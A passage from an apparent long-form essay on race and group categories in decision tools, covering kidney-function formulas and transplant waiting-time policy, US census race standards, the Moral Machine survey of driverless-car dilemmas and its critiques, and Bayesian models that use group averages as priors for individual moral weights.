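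It was also unclear who should record a patient's race. The patient could tick the box, or a receptionist, a doctor or an old record could supply the answer, so the same patient could get two different estimates of kidney function at two hospitals on the same day. Federal rules on racial data may work for counting people, but they don't resolve this because they have nothing to do with creatinine. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces how the rules changed. In 1977 the government told its agencies to put a person of mixed descent in the category that best matched "recognition in his community". Since 1997 it has preferred people's own answers, except where it is more practical for an observer to decide.

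The category "Black" also includes people of quite different origins. A European study, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, compared residents of African Surinamese and Ghanaian origin with residents of non-African descent. With the multiplier, the Surinamese group's average eGFR was 4.6 points above that of the non-African participants, and the Ghanaian group's was 3.2 points above. Without it, both groups' averages were roughly 9 to 10 points below that of the non-African participants. The choice of formula therefore determined which participants appeared to have healthier kidneys on average. Because all these figures are estimates, the comparison cannot show which formula was more accurate.

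### A formula without race

In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists and patients recommended a new formula. The National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities* reports that the task force, which included two African American patients, decided unanimously after ten months of research, debate and public comment.

For the 2021 formula, the developers removed the race multiplier and refitted all the other numbers without race as a variable. The new formula gives the 54-year-old man a result of 19.2 whatever his race, which falls between the earlier formula's results of 18 for a White patient and 20.9 for a Black patient.

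On July 27, 2022, OPTN, the network that writes the American transplant rules, banned formulas that include race. This helped new patients, but people already on the list had lost waiting time. From January 5, 2023, hospitals had to search old records for evidence that a Black candidate's estimate had been above 20 with the multiplier and would have been 20 or lower without it. If they found it, OPTN moved the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that estimate.

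To find these patients, hospitals needed the racial category that OPTN had just banned from the formula. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* directs them to a data file of candidates whose recorded race included African American or Black. A patient whose laboratory had marked them as Black but whose transplant record listed another race would not be in that file. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) describes the general dilemma that a system will reproduce the inequality in its data if it ignores race, but relies on categories that are themselves unequal if it uses race.

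More than 21,000 Black candidates gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. In the first six months, 506 of them received a kidney, according to UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network, though some would have received one anyway. A March 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* compared transplant rates before and after the policy and found that it was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients*.

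HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) calls the design quasi-experimental, meaning nobody assigned patients to the policy at random. The ban on the old formula took effect only six months before the waiting-time policy, so it may account for some of the increase. But HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in transplants from living donors, and this makes the waiting-time policy a more likely cause, because waiting time matters only for kidneys from deceased donors. Deceased-donor transplants did not change significantly for non-Black candidates either. The total number of transplants was rising slightly, and any loss to other candidates would have been spread over a very large group.

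In June 2026 a coalition of pharmacy organizations and the National Kidney Foundation (2026) called for using race-free eGFR in medication decisions. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, finds that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

### The case for keeping race

Some kidney specialists objected that the change would make estimates less accurate. An estimate that is too low can lead doctors to reduce the doses of drugs that the kidneys clear, or to tell a healthy person that she has a chronic disease. In a 2020 commentary that MDedge quotes, the nephrologist Andrew Levey and his co-authors asked for a "more cautious approach" that would keep estimates accurate without disadvantaging any racial group. They proposed telling patients how the formula used race, making allowance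 for those who declined to identify with a race, and involving patients in the decisions that followed.

Evidence supports the objection. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests for people with diabetes, reports that the 2021 formula slightly underestimates filtration in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in everyone else, for whom the 2009 formula was more accurate. One would expect this from a formula that gives 19.2 whatever the patient's race. The European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 formula but gives no separate value for Black patients, on the grounds that fewer Black people live in Europe. A laboratory that follows its advice would put the 54-year-old at 18, so his result now depends on whether he is tested in Europe or the United States.

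The best reply is to measure cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter out. Its level in the blood depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that the 2021 formulas combining cystatin C with creatinine were more accurate and left smaller differences between Black and non-Black patients. The American task force, the European federation, and Levey and his co-authors all recommend wider use of the test.

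So the specialists who defended using race in the formula had a good point about creatinine, but it supports a second blood test more strongly than it supports the check box. The box was an easy substitute for a fact about the patient that a laboratory could measure. A group average for moral standards is a similar substitute, and the equivalent of the second test is to ask the person about their own standards.

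### Official categories

The government's racial categories, which hospitals and software companies could borrow to avoid defining race themselves, also change. The 1977 standards had four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. Hispanic origin was a separate question. In 1997 the government split Asians and Pacific Islanders into two categories. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the standards, revised them to merge race and Hispanic origin into a single question, add a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, and make agencies collect more detailed answers by default (OMB, 2024).

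The 1997 standards classified Americans of Lebanese descent as White, and the new ones classify them as Middle Eastern or North African. If a program stores an average of White Americans' values, moving everyone in the new category out of the White one will change that average, even if nobody's values change. It is also unclear how many people would move. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) puts the population in 2024 at 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language.

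The 2024 standards are officially in effect, but much of the government does not have to follow them yet. OMB (2026) extended the deadline for agencies to submit their plans a second time, to March 28, 2027, and agencies have until September 28, 2029 to comply, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. They may never have to comply. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that Trump administration officials were considering not using the new categories.

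In September 2026 the administration went further and proposed removing race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. The proposed rule, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), calls race an "immaterial" personal characteristic. The bureau could still ask about race in other surveys or take the information from government records. Civil rights advocates object that officials would then have more power to determine a person's race (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The bureau has not said how it would produce detailed counts without asking people. The public had submitted 149,928 comments when the comment period closed on November 2, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal. The bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by April 1, 2027.

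### People who change category

Individuals move between categories even when the list stays the same. The census counted 9 million Americans as being of two or more races in 2010 and 33.8 million, or 10.2 percent of the population, in 2020. Births cannot explain an increase of almost 25 million. The country had about 39 million births in that decade, so more than three in five of the babies would have had to be multiracial. Most of the increase must therefore be people whose category changed between the two censuses.

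Some of them had started to describe themselves differently. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing, so others may have been put in a new category despite answering much as before. In 2020, a coding mistake briefly caused some Brazilians to be counted as Hispanic, but deliberate improvements can also change how people are classified.

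If a hospital had copied its patients' race from their census answers, some patients' estimated kidney function would have risen by 15.9 percent or fallen by 13.7 percent between 2010 and 2020 only because their recorded race had changed, not for any medical reason. A program that based its first guess about someone's morals on the same data would have changed that guess just as arbitrarily.

### Categories in research on fair algorithms

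Even researchers who study whether algorithms discriminate use racial categories inconsistently. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that dealt with race and fairness at the field's leading conference from 2018 to 2020. The 24 papers that used specific racial categories used 14 different sets between them. The most common set, in 11 papers, was Black and White. Two papers used skin tone instead of race. None used the exact categories of the US census.

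One paper reported results for seven categories, then for five, then for two. It did not explain whether the Asian and Hispanic people in the first analysis were counted as "Other" in the second.

Only three of the 24 papers reported how they handled multiracial people. One gave them a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one left them out. These choices can change an audit's result. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of 450 White applicants, 40 percent of 450 Black applicants, and 75 percent of 100 applicants with one Black and one White parent. The gap in approval rates between White and Black applicants is 20 percentage points if the auditor leaves out the third group, about 16 if she counts its members as both Black and White, and about 14 if she counts them only as Black. If the legal limit were 15 points, the lender would pass only under the last method.

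Only 13 of the 60 papers gave reasons for their categories, and the reasons were often practical. Some algorithms could handle only two groups. Some researchers kept the categories already in their data, such as those of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. One team had no data on race or any other sensitive trait, so it used the first yes-or-no column in the dataset instead.

Abdu and colleagues object that most researchers neither explain nor defend their choice of categories. They do not think every paper should use the same list. Skin tone, for instance, is a sensible choice for a study of face recognition because default camera settings suit lighter skin. Their evidence is limited because one person classified all the papers, which came from the first three years of a single conference. But Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found little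 attention to why researchers choose particular categories or how people end up in them.

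## The Moral Machine survey of driverless-car dilemmas

Moral weights cannot be measured directly, but researchers can ask people what they would choose and work out which weights fit their answers. The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.6 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues argue that engineers and ethicists cannot settle the rules for such cars alone, because people who find the rules unacceptable may refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road.

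### How the survey worked

The Moral Machine site opened in June 2016 and later appeared in ten languages. Visitors see two outcomes of the same crash and click on the one they prefer. In one example, the car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its own passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Someone who lets the pedestrians die may want to save the boy, punish jaywalking or leave the car on its course, so one answer reveals little about their reasons.

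To separate people's motives, the researchers varied nine features over millions of crashes: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. According to the manuscript version, *The Moral Machine Experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, each session has 13 crashes. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test the first six features, with two crashes for each. The last three features vary at random throughout. In the crashes about age, each younger character on one side has an older counterpart of the same sex on the other, so the groups have the same size and sex ratio.

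The researchers inferred each player's country from the internet address of their computer or phone. The woman from São Paulo would count as American if she played at home in Boston and as Brazilian if she played while visiting her parents. About 493,000 players also filled in an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, but not their ethnicity. Race was not one of the nine features either. The Moral Machine therefore cannot show how the values of ethnic groups differ, or whether players would value people of one race above those of another.

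Players chose to take part, and most of those who filled in the survey were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues compared the American respondents with census data and reweighted their answers so that underrepresented groups counted for more. This did not change the direction or order of the effects, except for the small preference between pedestrians and passengers. The correction covers only gender, age, income and education, so it cannot adjust for other differences between the players and the general population.

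### What an effect of 0.49 means

The researchers summarized each preference as an average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability of being spared when one feature changes, averaged over all the others. For age, this is

effect = probability of sparing the younger group − probability of sparing the older group.

The result was 0.49, where 0 would mean that players saved the younger and older groups equally often and 1 that they always saved the younger one. Because the car always spares exactly one group, the two probabilities add up to 1, so they must be 0.745 and 0.255. Players therefore saved the younger group about three times out of four.

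Very different populations can produce the same effect. Every player could favor the young about three times out of four, with the choice depending on the other details of the crash. Or 49 percent of players could always save the young while the other 51 percent ignore age and so save the young half the time by chance. The young would then survive in 49 + 25.5 = 74.5 percent of crashes, and the effect would again be 0.49. An effect of this size is therefore compatible with a majority who think age should not matter at all.

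*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The strongest were for sparing humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old. The weakest were for sparing pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and for leaving the car on its course (0.06). The preference for sparing women over men was 0.12.

None of the six traits in the optional survey reversed a preference. For instance, men and women both favored sparing women, though women did so more strongly. Awad and colleagues report that these traits shifted each preference by less than 0.1, which they consider too little to matter to policymakers. A shift of 0.1 is small next to 0.49, but even a shift of 0.05 would be large next to the effect of 0.12 for sex.

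### Three clusters of countries

For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players, the researchers calculated the nine effects separately. They then standardized each effect by subtracting its average over all countries and dividing by its standard deviation. The distance between two countries is

distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²],

where a₁ to a₉ are one country's standardized effects and b₁ to b₉ are the other's. A computer program started with every country in its own cluster. At each step it merged the two clusters whose merger added least to the variation within clusters.

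This produced three large clusters. The Western one contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The same clusters appeared when the researchers analyzed only players who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably do not explain them.

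The preferences for sparing young people and people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern players also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference than players elsewhere for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who obeyed the law varied little across the three clusters.

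These differences are mostly in how strong a preference is. In nearly every country players favored women over men. Awad and colleagues plot the age effect for 87 countries on a scale marked from 0.4 to 0.6, so even the weakest preference for the young was well above zero. Players in a country with an effect of 0.4 save the younger group in 70 percent of crashes, and those in a country with an effect of 0.6 save it in 80 percent. Knowing a player's country would not improve a guess about their choice, just as knowing someone's ethnic group would not help if 70 percent of one group and 80 percent of another answered yes.

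Standardizing the effects hides how large the differences between countries are. If all countries fell between 0.4 and 0.6 on one feature and between 0.05 and 0.07 on another, both features would still count equally in the distances between countries. The clusters are therefore a good guide to which countries resemble each other, but not to how much they disagree.

The figures for small countries are also imprecise. The number of players per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each play one session, they make about 200 decisions in crashes that test the effect of age, and the margin of error for that effect is about 0.12 in either direction. That is more than half the distance from 0.4 to 0.6. If a carmaker used a separate setting for every country, the settings would partly reflect who happened to visit the website.

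The scores on the project's public website are also easy to misread. The site rescales each preference so that the country with the weakest one gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores to audit robots that language models control. For sparing the young, China has a score of 0.10, Japan 0.28, the United States 0.63 and Mexico 0.68. Japan's score of 0.00 for saving more lives means only that its players had the weakest preference of the 117 countries ranked, not that they do not care how many people die. If the effects for age ran from 0.4 to 0.6, China's 0.10 would stand for an effect of 0.42 and the American 0.63 for about 0.53, and players would save the young in 71 percent of crashes in China and 76 percent in the United States.

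### What national differences go with

The country averages do not seem to be mostly noise, because they partly agree with the results of a very different survey. Awad and colleagues measured how far each of 72 countries was from the United States in its Moral Machine preferences, and compared this with its cultural distance from the United States in the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.49, so players from countries culturally closer to the United States tended to make choices more like those of American players, although there were many exceptions.

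Players in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives, while players in collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues link this weaker preference to the respect that collectivistic cultures give older people. Players in rich countries with strong legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers, perhaps because they expect others to obey the rules.

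Players in more economically unequal countries favored executives over homeless people more strongly, with a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. The researchers suggest that people who regularly see inequality may absorb it into their moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may affect both how much inequality people tolerate and how they play. In either case, a car that followed local averages would copy any injustice behind them, and would give homeless people the least protection in the countries where they are probably already worst off.

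### The German rules

In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving. Awad and colleagues described them the next year as the only official guidelines so far on the ethical choices of driverless cars. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. The players' choices mostly matched this rule, although they spared a lone criminal less often than a lone dog when the researchers compared each with an ordinary adult. A car that followed that ranking would hit a criminal to spare a dog, which rule 7 forbids.

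Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The ban clearly conflicts with the players' preference for sparing younger people (an effect of 0.49) and with their weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and executives. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain its reasons and face a backlash once a car kills a child in such a crash, but they do not conclude that governments should follow the players' preferences.

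Under another German guideline, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Awad and colleagues doubt that this rule would transfer easily to other countries, because views about pedestrians who cross the road illegally vary so much.

### When players may treat people equally

The conflict with rule 9 may result from the format of the Moral Machine's questions. Players must choose whom to kill and cannot answer that a feature should not count. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to versions of the questions with or without that option. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women. Among those who could also answer that cars should treat men and women equally, 97.9 percent gave that answer.

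The 87.7 percent is much higher than the Moral Machine's figure of 56 percent of crashes in which women were saved, which corresponds to an effect of 0.12. This is probably because Bigman and Gray asked about sex alone, so even a faint preference for women decided the answer. On the website, a player with the same faint preference could let something else decide, such as who was crossing legally.

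The effect on other features was smaller. When respondents had to choose, 96.1 percent saved children over the elderly, but 77.3 percent preferred equal treatment when that was an option. For the number of lives, 60 percent still wanted cars to save more people, and 39.7 percent chose equal treatment.

Bigman and Gray also imagined a version of the Moral Machine that forces people to choose between killing black people and killing white people. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that anyone wants to share the road with racist cars. They say the same argument applies to age, sex and status. The example is especially useful for a designer who wants moral weights for ethnic groups, because people who are asked to rank races in a survey will do so even if they think no such ranking should exist. The American kidney researchers avoided this problem by first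 asking which attributes were acceptable grounds for priority.

### The reply and its sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their reply to Bigman and Gray, pointed out that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. One could just as accurately word the third as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and far fewer would choose it. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study with 843 Americans in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though it remained the majority view on most personal features.

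| Feature | Moral Machine effect | Wanted cars to ignore it, Bigman and Gray's second study |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.12 | 92.6% |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 88.8% |
| Social status | 0.35 | 84.7% |
| Obeying the law | 0.35 | at most 46.9% |
| Age | 0.49 | 61.1% |
| Number of lives | 0.51 | 17.9% |

Fewer people wanted cars to ignore the features that had stronger effects on the website, except for obeying the law. The two surveys may hardly disagree on age. In the second study, 38.8 percent wanted cars to save the young. If those people always saved the young on the website and everyone else ignored age, the effect would be about 0.39, not far from the website's 0.49. The same calculation for status gives at most 0.15, but the effect on the website was 0.35, so many players must have favored executives without wanting cars to do so.

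In their reply, the Moral Machine researchers reported the same gap in previously unpublished data. After a session, players could move nine sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was away from the midpoint for species, number, age and obeying the law, and at the midpoint for sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving. Status was the only feature on which the sliders clearly contradicted the choices. Players had favored executives in the crashes but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

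This does support the website's finding on age, but each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices. Paulo and colleagues suspect that players were reluctant to contradict themselves and so left the sliders close to where they started. On sex, fitness and status, the slider results support Bigman and Gray.

The reply also argues that participants who thought age should not count could have ignored it in every crash, and that the effect would have disappeared if millions had done so. But the survey had about 2.3 million participants, so nearly all of them would have had to ignore age. If a bare majority had ignored it, the effect could still have been 0.49.

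In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake and whether the car had to swerve, while the other's also depended on people's age, sex and status. Most respondents (89.9 percent) chose the first car. All three studies covered only Americans and Britons, so they cannot show whether the wish for equal treatment is as common in the Eastern and Southern clusters.

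### Equal treatment and impartiality

A programmer who wanted to follow the 97.9 percent would still not know what the car should do. Suppose a car will kill a woman if it stays on course and a man if it swerves. It could choose at random, which gives both the same chance, or always stay on course, which ignores their sex but leaves the woman with no chance. Both rules avoid favoring men or women, and Bigman and Gray's respondents may have had either, or neither, in mind.

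In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that "impartiality" better describes what most people want. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. Impartiality in this sense only excludes certain reasons for a choice, so the car also needs a decision rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, alternating between the options from one crash to the next, or saving as many people as possible.

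The choice of rule can matter a great deal. If one person is on one side and three are on the other, a coin toss gives the three no better chance of survival than the one. In another of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A random choice among the three options may kill both. The rule of saving the most lives excludes staying on course but does not determine which way to swerve. A sensible program would combine the rules and toss a coin between left and right.

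The researchers gave 102 participants nine dilemmas to see which rules people prefer. Each dilemma offered one impartial rule and two answers that each favored one side, such as killing the doctor or killing the homeless person. Participants chose the impartial rule 76 percent of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67 percent when it was to choose at random, and 61 percent when it was to alternate. They chose it in 90 percent of the dilemmas about sex and 74 percent of those about status, but in only 41 percent of those about age.

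With so few people, each of these figures could be wrong by several points, but support for ignoring age fell from 77 to 61 percent when Bigman and Gray mentioned killing, and fell further when Paulo and colleagues spelled out what the car would do. Opposition to distinctions by sex persisted under every wording. So rule 9 seems to have broad support on sex and much less on age.

Some people may not regard a preference for children as partial. The 2025 paper also mentions a broader definition, under which an impartial choice may take account of morally relevant differences. People who think a child's longer remaining life is relevant could then save the child and call the choice impartial. This brings back the original disagreement, since people would have to agree on which differences are relevant.

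### Other dilemmas in other countries

The Moral Machine site also offered the older trolley problems, which give no personal details about the people involved, except that one of them is large. In each, an empty boxcar is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a man can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the loop version, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because the one person's body stops it. In the footbridge version, the man has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

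Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analyzed the answers of 70,000 participants. On average across countries, 81 percent accepted the sacrifice in the switch version, 72 percent in the loop version and 51 percent in the footbridge version. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the levels varied. Participants in China and Japan accepted sacrifice much less often than Americans. Earlier studies often compared only these countries. Awad and colleagues think this exaggerated the difference between East and West, because the United States is among the most accepting Western countries and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones.

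More people accepted sacrifice in countries where friends and acquaintances are easier to replace, with a correlation of 0.67 for the switch version. The researchers propose that accepting sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which matters more where relationships are hard to replace. If that is right, some of the difference between countries may be in what people are willing to say. This sample was also unbalanced, since 75 percent of those who described themselves were men and 75 percent were younger than 32.

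*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that a similar later study, with different participants in 45 countries, gave results broadly consistent with the Moral Machine's. Bago, Hartanto and Tiong (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, found that whether the sacrifice required physical force affected people's judgments in all three of the Moral Machine's clusters. They found no strong link between individualism or collectivism and those judgments. This casts some doubt on individualism as a general explanation of national differences, although the trolley problems did not cover age, where the Moral Machine had found one of its clearest contrasts.

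Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how cars should distribute risk in situations closer to ordinary driving than the Moral Machine's dilemmas. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts risk from one person to another without choosing anyone to kill. The answers were "strikingly similar" across cultures. In every country, the vast majority did not simply try to make accidents as unlikely as possible. The study is not a replication of the Moral Machine, but it suggests that some of the national differences found there may depend on its artificial dilemmas, in which deaths were certain and the car knew people's age and status perfectly.

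### What regulators ask of driverless cars

Regulators also deal mostly with risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines the rules that the United Nations, the European Union, Germany and Britain use to approve automated vehicles. The UN and EU define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, mainly to life and limb. German regulation is less consistent, and in places seems to require zero risk. Germany was early to pass a comprehensive law on self-driving cars, but Paulo and colleagues judged in 2024 that its treatment of moral dilemmas was still ambiguous.

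A limit on unreasonable risk leaves open how a car should divide the remaining risk among the people around it. Two cars could meet the same limit even if one gave everyone equal weight and the other gave its passengers twice as much weight as pedestrians. So the public cannot learn from approval under such a standard whether an operator's software contains moral weights, or whose values they reflect.

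## Group values as a Bayesian prior

A country's average from the Moral Machine shows a carmaker what players there tended to choose, but it is weak evidence of what a particular passenger would choose. A program can estimate her values better if it starts from the group's average and adjusts the estimate as she answers questions. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built such a model from the website's data in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). It is the most direct proposal for moral starting values that vary by culture.

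### From a crash to a probability

The model describes each outcome of a crash as a list of counts. The website's crashes involve 20 kinds of character, such as an old man, a female doctor or a dog, and a few circumstances, such as crossing on a red light. Kim and colleagues convert these into 18 more general features. An old man, for example, adds one to the counts for "human", "male" and "old", so answers about old men also carry information about old women.

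Each respondent has a moral weight for every feature. The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum

utility = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₈f₁₈,

where f₁ is the count of the first feature among the survivors and w₁ is the respondent's weight for it. A logistic curve turns the difference between the two utilities into a probability:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of swerving − utility of staying)).

Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to each human, 0.9 to being young, −0.3 to being old, −0.1 to swerving and 0 to everything else. If the car stays on course, one young woman survives, for a utility of 1.9. If it swerves, two old men survive, for a utility of 2 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.3. The utility of swerving is 0.6 lower, so under the model this person would swerve with a probability of 35 percent.

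The size of the weights also reflects how consistently someone answers. Doubling all of this person's weights would leave her priorities the same but lower the probability to 23 percent. Someone who clicks carelessly will therefore seem to have weaker values, which complicates any comparison between countries.

Kim and colleagues checked the model's probabilities against the response times of 1,727 American players. Players took longer to decide when the predicted chance of swerving was near one half, so the model seems to capture which choices people find hard.

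### From a group to a person

A player who finishes one session has answered 13 questions, too few to determine 18 weights. The model fills the gap with information from other people. It assumes that the weights of a group's members follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the group values:

w_person ~ Normal(w_group, Σ).

Here w_group lists the group's 18 average weights, and Σ is the 18-by-18 covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight, which is large where members of the group disagree. The other entries show how each pair of weights varies together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too. Suppose the two weights have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. If a woman's weight for infants is 1 point above her group's average, the model raises its estimate of her weight for pregnancy by 0.8 points, even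 if she has never judged a crash involving a pregnant woman.

The group values need a prior of their own, which is

w_group ~ Normal(0, Σ).

Before any answers are added, the model thus treats every group as indifferent on average to every feature, including whether a victim is a human or a pet. This is a poor guess about any real society, but because it is the same for all of them, any difference between the Danish and Japanese values has to come from the answers. Σ also has a standard prior, called LKJ, set to make weak correlations somewhat more likely than strong ones.

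Bayes' rule then estimates all the unknowns together:

P(weights, group values, Σ | answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights | group values, Σ) × P(group values) × P(Σ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A set of numbers is probable if it makes people's actual answers likely without placing the people too far from their group.

Kim and colleagues illustrated the model by fitting it to 99 randomly chosen players from Denmark, who had given 1,287 yes-or-no answers. It produced one set of Danish group values and a separate set of weights for each Dane, and the weights differ visibly among the three Danes they show. The covariance matrix alone has 171 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from that many answers, so the Danish correlations probably partly reflect the prior.

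### How the label loses influence

Partial pooling estimates a person's values from both their own answers and their group's average. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), which applies it to choices about giving money away, explains that pulling individual estimates towards the group mean reduces overfitting, the error of mistaking noise in a few answers for a real pattern.

For a single weight, the arithmetic is short. Each source counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

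combined estimate = (group mean / group variance + own estimate / own variance) / (1 / group variance + 1 / own variance).

For example, a group's weight for youth might have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. A woman in the group has given only a few answers, so her own estimate of 1.5 has a variance of 0.75. The combined estimate is (2 + 2) / (4 + 1.33) = 0.75, much closer to the group mean than to her own estimate. If she gave nine times as many answers and they still gave 1.5, the variance of her estimate would fall to a ninth and the combined estimate would be (2 + 18) / (4 + 12) = 1.25.

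Now suppose a clerk had put her in another group, with a mean of −0.5 and the same variance.

| | Few answers | Nine times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Group mean −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gap due to the label | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The group label still matters in the second column. If the first column represented one session of 13 crash scenarios, the second would represent 117, and few people will answer that many before asking a machine to do something.

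The spread within the group matters as much as the number of answers. If the first group's variance were 2.25, nine times as large, the woman's few answers would bring the estimate to 1.25. A hierarchical model estimates this spread from the data, so it gives less weight to a group's average when its members disagree.

The example also exaggerates how far apart real groups tend to be. If its two groups were equal in size, half of the variation in this weight would lie between them. Desmet and colleagues found an average of 1.2 percent between ethnic groups in the same country. At that level, the two means would be 0.11 apart, and the label would shift the woman's estimate by about 0.08 at first and 0.03 later. The real gaps are probably somewhat larger because survey answers are noisy, but an ethnic label would usually do little harm or good in such a model.

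### Tests of the model

To test the model's predictions, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 players with at least one complete session. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people from these players, fitted the model to each person's first eight judgments and had it predict the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two gave everybody the same weights, one for the original characters and the other for the more general features. The third estimated each person's weights separately, without using other people's data.

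The hierarchical model and the two models with common weights became more accurate as the samples grew. The model that treated each person separately did not, because it didn't use one respondent's answers to make predictions about another. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's lead over the second model to its individual weights, and its lead over the separate-person model to its use of group information.

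But the researchers in this test treated all the players in a sample as one group, whatever country they came from. The test therefore supports borrowing information from other people, but it doesn't show whether those people should share one's nationality or ethnicity. To find out, one could fit the model once with people grouped by country and once with random groups of the same sizes, then compare the predictions for new people.

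*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) made a similar comparison outside ethics, using the same kind of normal prior to predict choices of trains, cars, beer and credit cards in seven datasets. Before a new person had made any choice, a prior fitted to other people's choices was 11 to 50 percentage points more accurate than one centered at zero. Adding the person's own characteristics, such as age, gender and income, gained another 7 or 8 points in two datasets and less than 2 in the other five. The two exceptions were London travel, where the records included driving licenses and car ownership, and beer, where they included the kind of beer people usually bought. None of the records included ethnicity. Most of the improvement came from knowing how people choose in general, and the personal characteristics that helped seem to have been those closely related to the choice itself.

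Knowing a person's nationality sometimes changes the best guess about their moral views. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* asked people in Britain and Japan which rule all driverless cars should follow. In Britain, 55.3 percent wanted cars to save the most people, while in Japan, 54.6 percent wanted them to save pedestrians. A program given only a person's country should predict the first answer in Britain and the second in Japan, but it would be wrong about nearly half the people in each.

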